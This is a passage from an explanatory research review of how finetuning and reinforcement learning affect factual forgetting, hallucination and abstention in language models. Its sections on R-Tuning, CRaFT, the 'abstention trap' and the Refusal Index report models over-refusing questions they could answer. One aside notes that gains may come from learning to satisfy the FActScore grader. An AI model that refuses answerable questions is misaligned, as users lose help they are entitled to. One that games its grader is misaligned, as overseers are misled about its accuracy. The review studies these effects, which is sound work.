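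The attention-only model never learned the facts that cause forgetting, so this result doesn't prove that forgetting happens in the feed-forward layers. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave intermediate results. With one part trained, the model learned 24.2% of the unknown facts and scored 88.3% on held-out facts. With another, it learned 8.6% and scored 91.8%. Forgetting increased with the amount of new knowledge, whichever weights stored it. In the 7B and 8B models, training all of the attention weights still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one type of attention matrix to prevent it. Self-distillation also worked in those models, reducing the loss from 11 to 12 points to 2 to 3.

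Both remedies also helped with Alpaca. Final accuracy on known facts was 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training, against 79.5% with ordinary finetuning. Out of 229 questions, that is 13 and 15 more correct answers, respectively.

A judge model also compared the models' responses to 200 instructions with reference responses, counting a tie as half a win. Self-distillation scored 52.3%, ordinary finetuning 50.5%, attention-only training 47.2% and the base model 38.8%. The base model's result varied by 2 points between runs, so self-distillation and ordinary finetuning were about equally good at following instructions. The Alpaca test shows that the remedies can work on realistic data, but it can't identify the cause, because the researchers didn't vary the unknown facts in that test.

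### Less attention to the name in the question

Dang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the model stops using the name in the question properly. Attention weights set how much each token contributes to the next step of the computation. They sum to 1, so if the name gets less attention, the rest of the question gets more. A model that relies mostly on "When was … born?" can still produce a plausible year, but not the right one for a particular person.

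In experiments that increased the share of unknown facts in the training data, the model's attention to a person's name as it began its answer fell along with its accuracy. Both fell faster when the training data kept no known facts of the affected kind.

Ghosal and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this in 2024. They proved that, in a one-layer transformer, each training step shifts attention towards whichever part of the question better predicts the target. If the model has stored a fact only weakly, the general wording can predict the answer better than the subject's name, so attention moves to the wording. Every question about the same relation shares that wording, so the shift affects all subjects, including those the model knows well. The old facts remain in the weights but have less influence on the answer. Training on well-known facts moves attention back to the subject. Consistent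 with this, Llama 2 7B attended less to subjects after finetuning on obscure subjects than after finetuning on famous ones.

To test whether attention causes the errors, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before finetuning. This substantially reduced the errors, both on the kind of fact that had been new in training and on EntityQuestions. But on EntityQuestions, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, so the amount of attention to the name can't be the whole explanation. The penalty also limits how much the hidden states can change, which might have reduced interference.

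Another of their experiments suggests that the model hasn't lost the old facts. They trained it on unknown facts only, then finished with a batch of known facts that made up 20% of the data. This method, called KnownPatch, brought accuracy on other known facts close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. KnownPatch also helped with kinds of fact that were missing from the final batch. The test facts weren't in the training data, so the last batch can't have taught them again, and the model must have kept them throughout.

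The errors spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts in one reasoning task and tested it on variants of that task. When a variant used nearly the same words, accuracy fell by 18.8% if the meaning was also the same and by 16.6% if it was different, as when "odd number" became "even number". When the words were different, accuracy fell by 6.7% if the meaning was the same and by 5.9% if it was different. The experiment with invented places also showed an effect of overlap, but it varied only the names, while this one varied the wording of the questions.

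Some experiments find a change in attention, but in *How do language models learn facts?*, attention patterns hardly changed while the model forgot the people from its original training. A small network without attention layers forgot in much the same way. The researchers concluded that the new facts had corrupted old ones in the feed-forward layers. The feed-forward-only run by Kaplan and colleagues also supports this conclusion, because freezing the attention weights didn't reduce forgetting. It is weaker evidence, though, because attention patterns can still change with frozen weights if the hidden states that reach them change.

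The training conditions may explain some of the disagreement. For the model trained on invented biographies, the new people appeared in the same kinds of sentence as the old ones, so it had no new question format to learn. Dang and colleagues' models had to learn a question format from examples in which all facts of one kind were unknown. Their main runs also stopped after three epochs, when the model had learned about half of the unknown facts, while Kaplan and colleagues kept training until theirs had learned nearly all of them. Shifts in attention might cause most of the early damage, and interference might grow as the model stores more new facts.

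KnownPatch could help test this in the experiment with city-like names. If training on a final batch of known places outside Italy restored the right answer for Milan, the model had probably kept the fact and only stopped using it properly. The associative-memory equation doesn't obviously explain why training on the fact that Lyon is in France would help with Milan.

### What is left of the habit explanation

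There is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause of factual forgetting, at least for finetuning sets of the size used in these experiments. Resemblance between new and old facts clearly affects forgetting, and interference is the best-supported explanation for this effect. It is still unclear how much of the damage comes from changes in attention and how much from changes to the stored facts themselves.

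But the original conjecture was about fabrication on questions the model could never answer, and the forgetting tests leave those questions out. The model that learned a million identifiers kept almost all of its old knowledge, but it was also trained to name a country for a million places it had never encountered. That may have made it more likely to name a country for *any* unfamiliar place, and a test on a familiar place like Milan wouldn't reveal that.

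The same experiment could test this if researchers also asked the base model and both finetuned models about new invented places, some with city-like names and some with identifiers, and allowed them to answer "I don't know". If the model trained on identifiers fabricated more often than the base model while still answering correctly about Milan, fabrication and forgetting would have at least partly separate causes. The comparison with the base model is needed because fabrication may begin before finetuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, the model became overconfident about people it had never seen as soon as it began to learn facts about others during its original training.

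## What decides whether a model guesses or abstains when it does not know?

In 2024, Kang and colleagues proposed a general rule for how finetuning affects fabrication. They argue that a finetuned model answers unfamiliar questions with the kind of response that was paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data.

### The best blind guess

If a pretrained model already connects a question with its answer, finetuning only has to strengthen the connection. An unfamiliar example offers little to strengthen, but the model can still lower its training loss by learning which responses are common among such examples. The best it can do without using the question is a single distribution over responses:

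P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples.

L is the loss and sᵢ is the training signal for example i, which is a target response in SFT and a reward function in reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that the model learns this "blind guess" during finetuning and uses it whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

In SFT, the loss on a target is −ln of the probability the model gives it. Suppose the training data has ten unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, six with the target B and four with the target C. If the model gives B probability b and C probability c on each question, its total loss is −6 ln b − 4 ln c, which is lowest at b = 0.6 and c = 0.4. The loss is then 6.7, compared with 13.9 if the model gives four letters equal probability. If all ten targets were "I don't know", the model could bring the loss to zero by always abstaining.

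Memorising all ten answers would also bring the loss to zero. But models learn unknown facts slowly, as Gekhman and colleagues found, so the model can learn to guess blindly long before it memorises the answers.

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by finetuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One training set spread the targets evenly over the four letters, while in the other, the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

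A second experiment compared three sets of finetuning targets on TriviaQA. A model trained only on gold answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly abstained instead. The third model saw "I don't know" just as often in training, but on randomly chosen questions, and its tendency to abstain did not depend on whether it knew the answer. Selective abstention therefore depends on which questions are given the "I don't know" target, so a trainer who uses SFT needs some estimate of what the model knows.

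The formula is too simple for open questions, because a model can at least learn to answer "when" questions with a year. It probably has a different default guess for each kind of question, which would explain why fabricated answers usually look plausible. The experiments also used only one small model, and Kang and colleagues left open what happens with partly familiar questions.

### How confident a model must be for an answer to pay

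Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses instead of giving it targets, so the rewards determine whether the model should guess or abstain when it doesn't know.

Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the model has a probability q of being right, the expected reward for answering is

2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3.

They compared two rewards for abstaining. When abstaining also earned −3, answering was better for any q above zero, so even a random guess among four letters (expected reward −1.75) was worth making. When abstaining earned 0, answering paid only if 5q − 3 > 0, which means q > 0.6. In general, the break-even confidence is

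(reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a correct answer − reward for a wrong answer).

On both MMLU and TriviaQA, models trained with the first reward guessed more as questions became less familiar, while those trained with the second abstained more.

Before this training, the researchers had finetuned the models to abstain on 50% of MMLU questions and 40% of TriviaQA questions. This step matters because reinforcement learning can only reward abstention if the model sometimes abstains.

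### When the reward model does not know either

A gold answer is enough to grade a short reply but not a biography, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score long text. The reward model also has gaps in its knowledge, and Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in how it scores unfamiliar claims. It gave them high scores in general if all the unfamiliar claims in its training data were true, and low scores if they were all false.

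A reward model does more harm by overrating a claim than by underrating one. Suppose each true claim in a biography earns +2 and each false one −3, and a claim has a 30% chance of being true. Including it has an expected reward of 5 × 0.3 − 3 = −1.5, so the model should leave it out. A reward model that puts the chance at 90% would predict a reward of +1.5, and training would encourage the model to make such claims. If the reward model underrates a claim, the biography only loses some detail.

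Kang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on text from GPT-3.5, which contained many true claims that Llama 2 7B had no way to recognise as true. They trained a "conservative" one on text that Llama 2 7B had written itself. Whatever is unfamiliar to the reward model was then also unfamiliar to the writer, so those claims were mostly false and the reward model learned to distrust them. An automated fact-checking tool, FActScore, labelled 10,000 examples for each reward model. The table gives the average share of true facts in the text that the finetuned models wrote:

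| Training | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The two reinforcement-learning models produced about the same number of true facts, so the conservative one's advantage did not come just from writing less. But FActScore provided both the training labels and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from learning to write claims that FActScore marks as true.

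### Abstention rewards since 2025

Interest in these rewards grew after the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In the final version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing. OpenAI gives an example from two of its 2025 models in *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same research. On the SimpleQA test, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. o4-mini was therefore more accurate, with 24% correct compared with 22%. If each wrong answer cancelled a correct one, however, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

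Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used this kind of scoring as a training reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes the break-even confidence 50%. They trained with GRPO, a method that samples a group of responses to each question and makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Because abstaining scores 0, training discourages it only when the group's average is above zero, meaning that correct answers outnumber wrong ones. Each group therefore works like a small-sample estimate of whether the model knows the fact.

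Llama 3.1 8B was trained on one set of questions and tested on four, using a three-way reward that treats correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently. Without retrieved documents, this training reduced wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. A version with no separate reward for abstaining answered 36.7% of questions correctly and got the rest wrong. Supervised finetuning with "I don't know" as the target for unknown questions produced about as much abstention as the three-way reward, but only 19.9% correct answers.

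Changing the reward for abstaining had the effect that the break-even formula predicts. These results are for Llama with retrieved documents, on the dataset it was trained on:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their main score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is what that reward trains for. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2. The right reward depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the people who will use the model.

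### When the model stops answering

The same reward can lead a model to abstain on nearly everything. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores best in those groups. In one of their runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the abstention rate reached 100%. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, which gave the model nothing to learn from.

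Their alternative, KARL, judges what the model knows from each group during training. If at least one response in the group is correct, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1. To keep the model from giving up early, the first stage of training uses this reward for only half of the data and rewards nothing but correct answers on the rest. The table shows results on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries:

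| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, fixed reward (+1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, fixed reward (+1, 0, −1) | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

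KARL preserves more correct answers, and Gao and colleagues rate it best on a score that penalises heavy abstention. But for Qwen, the fixed reward does better if a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains. Qwen got only 23% of the questions right to begin with, so abstaining on 83% of them is less extreme than it looks.

KARL also lowers the confidence at which answering pays. Suppose that n other responses in the group attempt an answer, each with probability q of being right. Abstaining earns +1 only if all n are wrong, so on average answering is better when

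q > (1 − q)ⁿ.

With seven other attempts, the break-even confidence is about 20%. With one other attempt, it is 50%, and if every other response abstains, answering is worthwhile only if the model is certain. So the more a model abstains, the harder it becomes to stop. This calculation ignores how GRPO rescales rewards, but it may help explain why KARL needs its first stage. Without that stage, Llama abstained on half of the questions and got only 36.0% right.

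Abstention can also spread from questions a model can't answer to ones it can. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. Within ten training steps, the median probability that the model would attempt an easy question, measured on 500 held-out ones, fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When the researchers forced it to answer these questions, it still got 94–97% right. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000.

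Trainers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this can fail to prevent collapse into refusing. If P is the probability of answering, both the reward signal and the pull of the penalty contain the factor P(1 − P), so both shrink toward zero as P does, and the model gets stuck. A 7B model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps. The experiment was designed to meet the conditions for collapse, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so the result shows that collapse is possible but not how common it is.

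### Setting the threshold in the prompt

A single reward fixes a single level of caution, while a doctor and a quiz player may want different ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model the required confidence t and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with +1 for a correct one and 0 for abstaining. The break-even confidence is then t, so a penalty of 1 corresponds to 50%, 3 to 75% and 9 to 90%. (The preprint gives 2 for 75%, apparently by mistake.)

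In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on mathematics, and it abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave. A later explanation is that GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 responses with one wrong answer and 15 abstentions, the wrong answer's score after this division is −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 50%.

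In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) removed the division and limited the size of the rewards at high thresholds. As the target stated in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

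The training worked much less well for obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the researchers' 30B model got 8.3% of questions right when it had to answer, and its accuracy fell short of the target by 36.8 percentage points on average. A model that ignored the target and stayed at 8.3% would have fallen short by 37.5 points. The trained model did abstain more at high targets, but it was barely better at choosing which questions to answer. The researchers suggest that when most errors come from missing facts, there are few answerable questions for the model to identify.

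Another approach makes the model answer every question and state a confidence p, and leaves the decision to abstain until later. Wu and colleagues used a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. With a 30% chance of being right, for example, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.27. The model also can't fall into always answering "I don't know", because that option doesn't exist. Their 4B model, trained only on mathematics, had a calibration error on SimpleQA similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer questions correctly. But stated confidence did not solve the problem with obscure facts either. When He and colleagues applied the same thresholds to a 30B model trained to report its confidence, it missed the targets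 on SimpleQA-Verified by 36.7 points.

### Refusal that depends on the instruction

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model's chance of being right is above 10%. Even with this low threshold, Qwen3 4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% on SimpleQA and from 65.9% to 28.9% on TriviaQA, where correct answers also rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. For a second model, they report that wrong answers fell within the first 40 training steps and correct answers rose mostly afterwards.

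Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model would still refuse without an explicit instruction. They told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in half of the training prompts, but in none of the test prompts. Accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Perhaps the model almost never refused without the instruction during training, which would have left no refusals to reward, but they did not test this.

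The result concerns questions that have no answer, which a model might recognise from the wording, rather than facts the model doesn't know. It is still a reason for caution about relying on benchmark results, because users rarely add "say so if you don't know" to their questions. Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation.

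### Do the facts still need sorting in advance?

With the fixed three-way reward, the trainer mostly doesn't need a separate test of what the model knows, because the samples drawn during training take its place. The trainer still needs gold answers and a grader. Reinforcement learning also never trains the model to repeat a gold answer it didn't produce, so it avoids the kind of target Schulman worried about.

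Wei and colleagues tested whether sorting questions into known and unknown would help anyway. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, marked it as unknown if all were wrong, and then rewarded abstention on the unknown questions. This raised the average score (correct minus wrong answers) from 4.5 to 11.7 when the basic reward treated abstentions as errors, but lowered it from 25.6 to 23.2 when abstaining already earned 0. They suggest that the labels go out of date as the model changes during training, a problem KARL avoids by judging each group afresh.

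Sorting reappears in a different form in work on search agents, models that look up information before they answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) first measures how often a model that can't abstain gets each training question right. It then sets the reward for refusing to roughly one minus that rate, so refusing earns little on questions the model usually answers correctly. The method adjusts this reward during training to prevent collapse. Because it uses the measured rate directly, it doesn't need a cutoff between known and unknown facts.

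Even without labels for individual facts, a trainer should know how hard the dataset is overall. The collapse that Che and colleagues describe can happen only if answering every question would lose points. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, answering everything loses points when the model gets fewer than half of the questions right, as Llama 3.1 8B did on NaturalQuestions. With a penalty of 9, the threshold rises to 90%, and most sets of factual questions would fall below it. A trainer can estimate the success rate to within about 5 percentage points by sampling one answer to each of 400 randomly chosen questions, which is far less work than sorting every fact with SliCK.

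## Does teaching "I don't know" on unknown facts work, and what does it cost?

Supervised finetuning, unlike reinforcement learning, gives no feedback on the model's own answers, so someone has to decide which questions get "I don't know" as their target. Later studies often use a 2023 recipe as their baseline.

### R-Tuning

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the pretrained model each training question once. If the reply matches the gold answer, the question goes into a "certain" set. Otherwise it goes into an "uncertain" set. In the main version, every question keeps its gold answer, and a follow-up asks whether the model is sure it answered from its own knowledge. The target is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. Another version replaces each gold answer in the uncertain set with one of 16 phrases, such as "The answer is unknown."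 Both versions train for one epoch.

The main version still trains the model to give answers it didn't know, which Schulman warned against, but adds a warning to them. In most tests, this improved the ranking of answers by confidence, sometimes by very little. Average precision measures this ranking and is high when correct answers get more confidence than wrong ones. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 68.9 on MMLU, against 51.9 after ordinary finetuning, and 94.4 against 94.0 on ParaRel, a set of simple facts such as people's citizenship.

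The replacement version shows the cost of refusals more clearly. On the ParaRel questions it chose to answer, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 86.0% of the time, while ordinary finetuning gave 63.7% on all questions. The table converts these results into shares of all questions:

| LLaMA 7B on ParaRel | Kinds of fact in training | Other kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: correct | 37.8% | 34.4% |
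| Ordinary finetuning: correct | 63.7% | 43.4% |
| Ordinary finetuning: wrong | 36.3% | 56.6% |
| Refusal training: correct | 37.9% | 19.5% |
| Refusal training: wrong | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Refusal training: abstained | 55.9% | 71.9% |

The refusals were highly selective. Zhang and colleagues gave the base model only the questions that the refusal-trained model had agreed to answer, and it got 72.2% of them right. This implies that the refusal-trained model refused about 16% of the questions the base model could answer. Refusal also carried over to kinds of fact missing from the training data, but there the model refused 49% of the questions the base model could answer.

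Ordinary finetuning is a stricter comparison, because it taught the model to answer many questions that the base model had failed. Even if the ordinary model correctly answered every question that the model trained to say "I don't know" attempted, it must also have correctly answered at least 35% of the questions that model refused. Some of those correct answers may be good guesses, but a single reply before finetuning clearly underestimated what the model could answer afterwards.

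The recipe also needs a model that knows something about the subject. On MMLU, a 3-billion-parameter model answered about a fifth of the questions correctly, no better than guessing among four options, so its "certain" set must have been mostly lucky guesses. After refusal training, it answered 5.8% of the questions and got 22.0% of those right.

Zhang and colleagues also tested questions with no answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal, the Leogoteo. Models trained with the main version declined 87–99% of them, while models given ordinary finetuning declined 1–35%. These test sets contain no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%.

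### Five wrong answers for each correct one

Gekhman and colleagues tested relabelling on PaLM 2-S in 2024, using a training set in which half of the facts were Unknown. They replaced the gold answers to those facts with "I don't know" and left the rest alone. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. As shares of all test questions, the results are:

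| Targets for Unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Gold answers, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the model trained on relabelled data gave 6.7 percentage points fewer correct answers than the ordinary model and 34.6 points fewer wrong ones, so it avoided about five wrong answers for each correct answer it lost. If the ordinary model had abstained at random on the same number of questions, it would have lost 17.8 points of correct answers.

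Whether this is a good trade depends on what mistakes and refusals cost. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs k and an abstention costs s. Relabelling is then better if

34.6k > 6.7 + 41.3s.

If abstentions do no harm, relabelling is worthwhile when k, the harm of a mistake relative to the benefit of a correct answer, exceeds 0.19. If each abstention does half as much harm as a correct answer does good, perhaps because the user has to look the fact up, k has to exceed 0.79.

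Gekhman and colleagues also concluded that relabelling seems to reduce the damage from long training, because accuracy on answered questions was 61.8% both at early stopping and after 50 epochs. But the share of all questions answered correctly still fell by 1.9 points between the two, compared with 4.2 points for the model trained on gold answers. The relabelled model also abstained more, so over-refusal probably replaced some of the factual forgetting.

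The model abstained on some Known facts from the start. SliCK labelled 33% of the test facts Unknown, but the model abstained on 41.3%, so at least 8% of the test questions were over-refusals. This loss may be small if most of those facts were WeaklyKnown, since finetuned models usually get those wrong anyway.

### How a mistaken label spreads

R-Tuning tests each fact once, and with eight of the ten prompts for the invented fact about Harlow Glassworks, it would label the fact unknown. The target would then be "I don't know", and training on it would make the model less likely to say "Edith Marsh", a name it could sometimes recall.

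The damage can also reach questions that aren't in the training data. Take a group of half-known questions that the model can't tell apart, and suppose that a share f of them have "I don't know" as their target. As with the blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe, the training loss is lowest if the model gives "I don't know" a probability of f on every question in the group. The answers share the remaining 1 − f. If the model's favourite answer to a question gets a share a of that remainder, greedy decoding produces "I don't know" when

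f > (1 − f)a, or f > a / (1 + a).

When a = 0.4, giving 29% of the group "I don't know" as the target is enough to make the model decline every question in it, including those where its top answer is right. If the model gets 40% of these questions right when tested once, R-Tuning would label the other 60% unknown, about twice as many as needed.

This is a simplification, because real models can partly distinguish such questions and finetuning also changes the answers they are most likely to give. Kang and colleagues' experiment, which gave "I don't know" targets to random questions, shows the extreme case.

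### Two kinds of conflict in the labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trace over-refusal to two problems with labels based on correctness. One is "static conflict", where questions with similar hidden states get opposite targets. They found many such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.97. One likely reason is that correctness depends on the gold answer as well as on the model, so a model can be equally unsure about two questions and happen to guess one of them right.

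"Dynamic conflict" arises when finetuning helps the model recall facts it couldn't produce at first, but the targets for those facts are still "I don't know". To measure this, Zhu and colleagues finetuned a copy of the model on the facts it knew best and retested it on the rest. For Llama 3 8B, the probability of the correct option rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had been below one half. This counts any rise, however small, and random changes would raise about half of the probabilities. On TriviaQA, which was scored by the number of correct answers in ten samples, only 12–23% of such questions improved.

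Their remedy, CRaFT, addresses both problems:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how much its answers agree.
2. Finetune a copy on the facts it knows best, and measure again.
3. Discard the questions that the original model mostly fails but the copy answers better.
4. Among the remaining failures, use "I don't know" only for those with the least consistent answers. Among the known questions, keep the gold answers for those with the most consistent ones.
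5. Finetune the original model on this smaller set.

Step 4 picks the least consistent failures, so it tends to leave out questions where the model repeats the same false answer. The training data then does not directly discourage those errors.

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA and tested it on TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions. They also trained and tested it on MMLU. Each cell shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the rest are abstentions, apart from rounding:

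| | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 | 66.8 / 33.1 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 | 50.0 / 17.0 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 55.0 / 38.1 | 21.0 / 48.5 | 69.5 / 30.5 |
| Refusal labels from correctness alone | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 63.9 / 21.6 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 | 53.3 / 9.6 |

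CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, but it usually made the model refuse more. Across two models and four datasets, models trained with CRaFT gave fewer wrong answers than those trained on correctness labels in seven of eight comparisons, but also fewer correct answers in seven of eight. A variant that used consistency but skipped the second measurement came closer to that goal. On TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, both models gave more correct answers with this variant than with correctness labels, but also more wrong ones.

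The "I don't know" targets explain only some of the lost answers. Ordinary finetuning also cut Llama's correct answers on TriviaQA by 11.8 points, about half of CRaFT's loss of 23.3. Four out of five examples in the refusal training sets had "I don't know" as their target, and with a smaller share, the model might have lost fewer correct answers.

CRaFT comes out ahead on a score that Zhu and colleagues introduced, the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it geometrically, but it works out to

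correct − wrong × (correct before training / wrong before training).

This score is more informative than accuracy on the answered questions because a model that starts refusing at random scores zero. But the penalty for a wrong answer depends on how good the original model was. For Llama 3, a wrong answer cancels about two correct ones on TriviaQA but only 0.68 of one on NaturalQuestions, although nothing suggests that mistakes do less harm there. On TriviaQA, CRaFT scored 21.5, compared with 18.8 for correctness labels. On NaturalQuestions, CRaFT scored 0.4, while the original model scored 5.0 when it was simply told that it could say "I don't know".

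### Measuring refusals without setting a price

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that doesn't require deciding how to weigh wrong answers against refusals. This measure, the Refusal Index, is the rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it would get the question wrong. It equals 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

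Estimating these probabilities directly would take many samples, so Pan and colleagues run the test only twice. In the first run the model may refuse. In the second it has to answer the questions it refused. Each question then counts as refused or not, and as right or wrong. Assuming that the two underlying tendencies follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, they find the correlation ρ that best fits the four counts and convert it:

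Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model refuses 50 and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if it answered them all. The index is 0 if 25 of the refused questions are ones it would get wrong, and about 0.80 if 40 are. Five open-weight models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. In the hypothetical test, an index of 0.48 would mean the model could have answered about 17 of its 50 refused questions correctly.

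Prompts that made models more or less cautious changed the index much less than other scores. For five models on SimpleQA, the index varied by 9% of its average, compared with 22% for the F-score that SimpleQA uses. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, with the index varying by 23%. Telling a model to be careful therefore mostly changes how often it refuses, not how well it chooses which questions to refuse. More accurate models don't necessarily choose better either, since accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index across 16 models.

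The index is less dependable for comparing models than this stability suggests. Agreement between its rankings in eight test settings was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random rankings would give 0.25. It also doesn't measure whether a model refuses too often, because a model can rank questions perfectly by difficulty and still decline 90% of them. Evaluations of refusal training that use the index should also report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.

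### When irrelevant documents arrive with the question

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested refusal training on models that receive retrieved documents along with the question, as many deployed models do. They sorted facts into SliCK-style categories and held that the model should answer questions about HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. Over-refusal is the share of those questions the model declined, and overall accuracy counts both correct answers and justified refusals.

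| Documents in the prompt | Measure | Before training | R-Tuning | Training with irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over-refusal | 0% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| | Overall accuracy | 42.7% | 45.7% | 48.7% |
| Ten irrelevant | Over-refusal | 35.5% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| | Overall accuracy | 29.0% | 45.7% | 62.0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | Over-refusal | 0% | 6.6% | 17.1% |
| | Overall accuracy | 86.3% | 83.0% | 78.7% |

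Irrelevant documents made even the original model refuse questions about a third of the facts it knew, and R-Tuning almost doubled that share. The last column shows a model trained with irrelevant documents in every prompt to give the gold answer if it knew the fact and refuse if it didn't. This training reduced over-refusal when the documents were irrelevant, but it also taught the model to ignore documents in general, so the model did worst when one of them contained the answer.

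Training with relevant documents and gold answers eliminated over-refusal only because the model stopped refusing altogether. Zhou and colleagues had more success with a separate step that compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to decide whether to answer from memory, answer from the documents or abstain. Adding this step to the model in the last column raised overall accuracy with ten irrelevant documents to 72.9% and lowered over-refusal to 17.6%.

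The label "unknown" therefore applies only to questions asked without documents. Even if "I don't know" is the right target in that setting, it can be wrong once a search has found the answer.

### Does the model have a signal for unfamiliar names?

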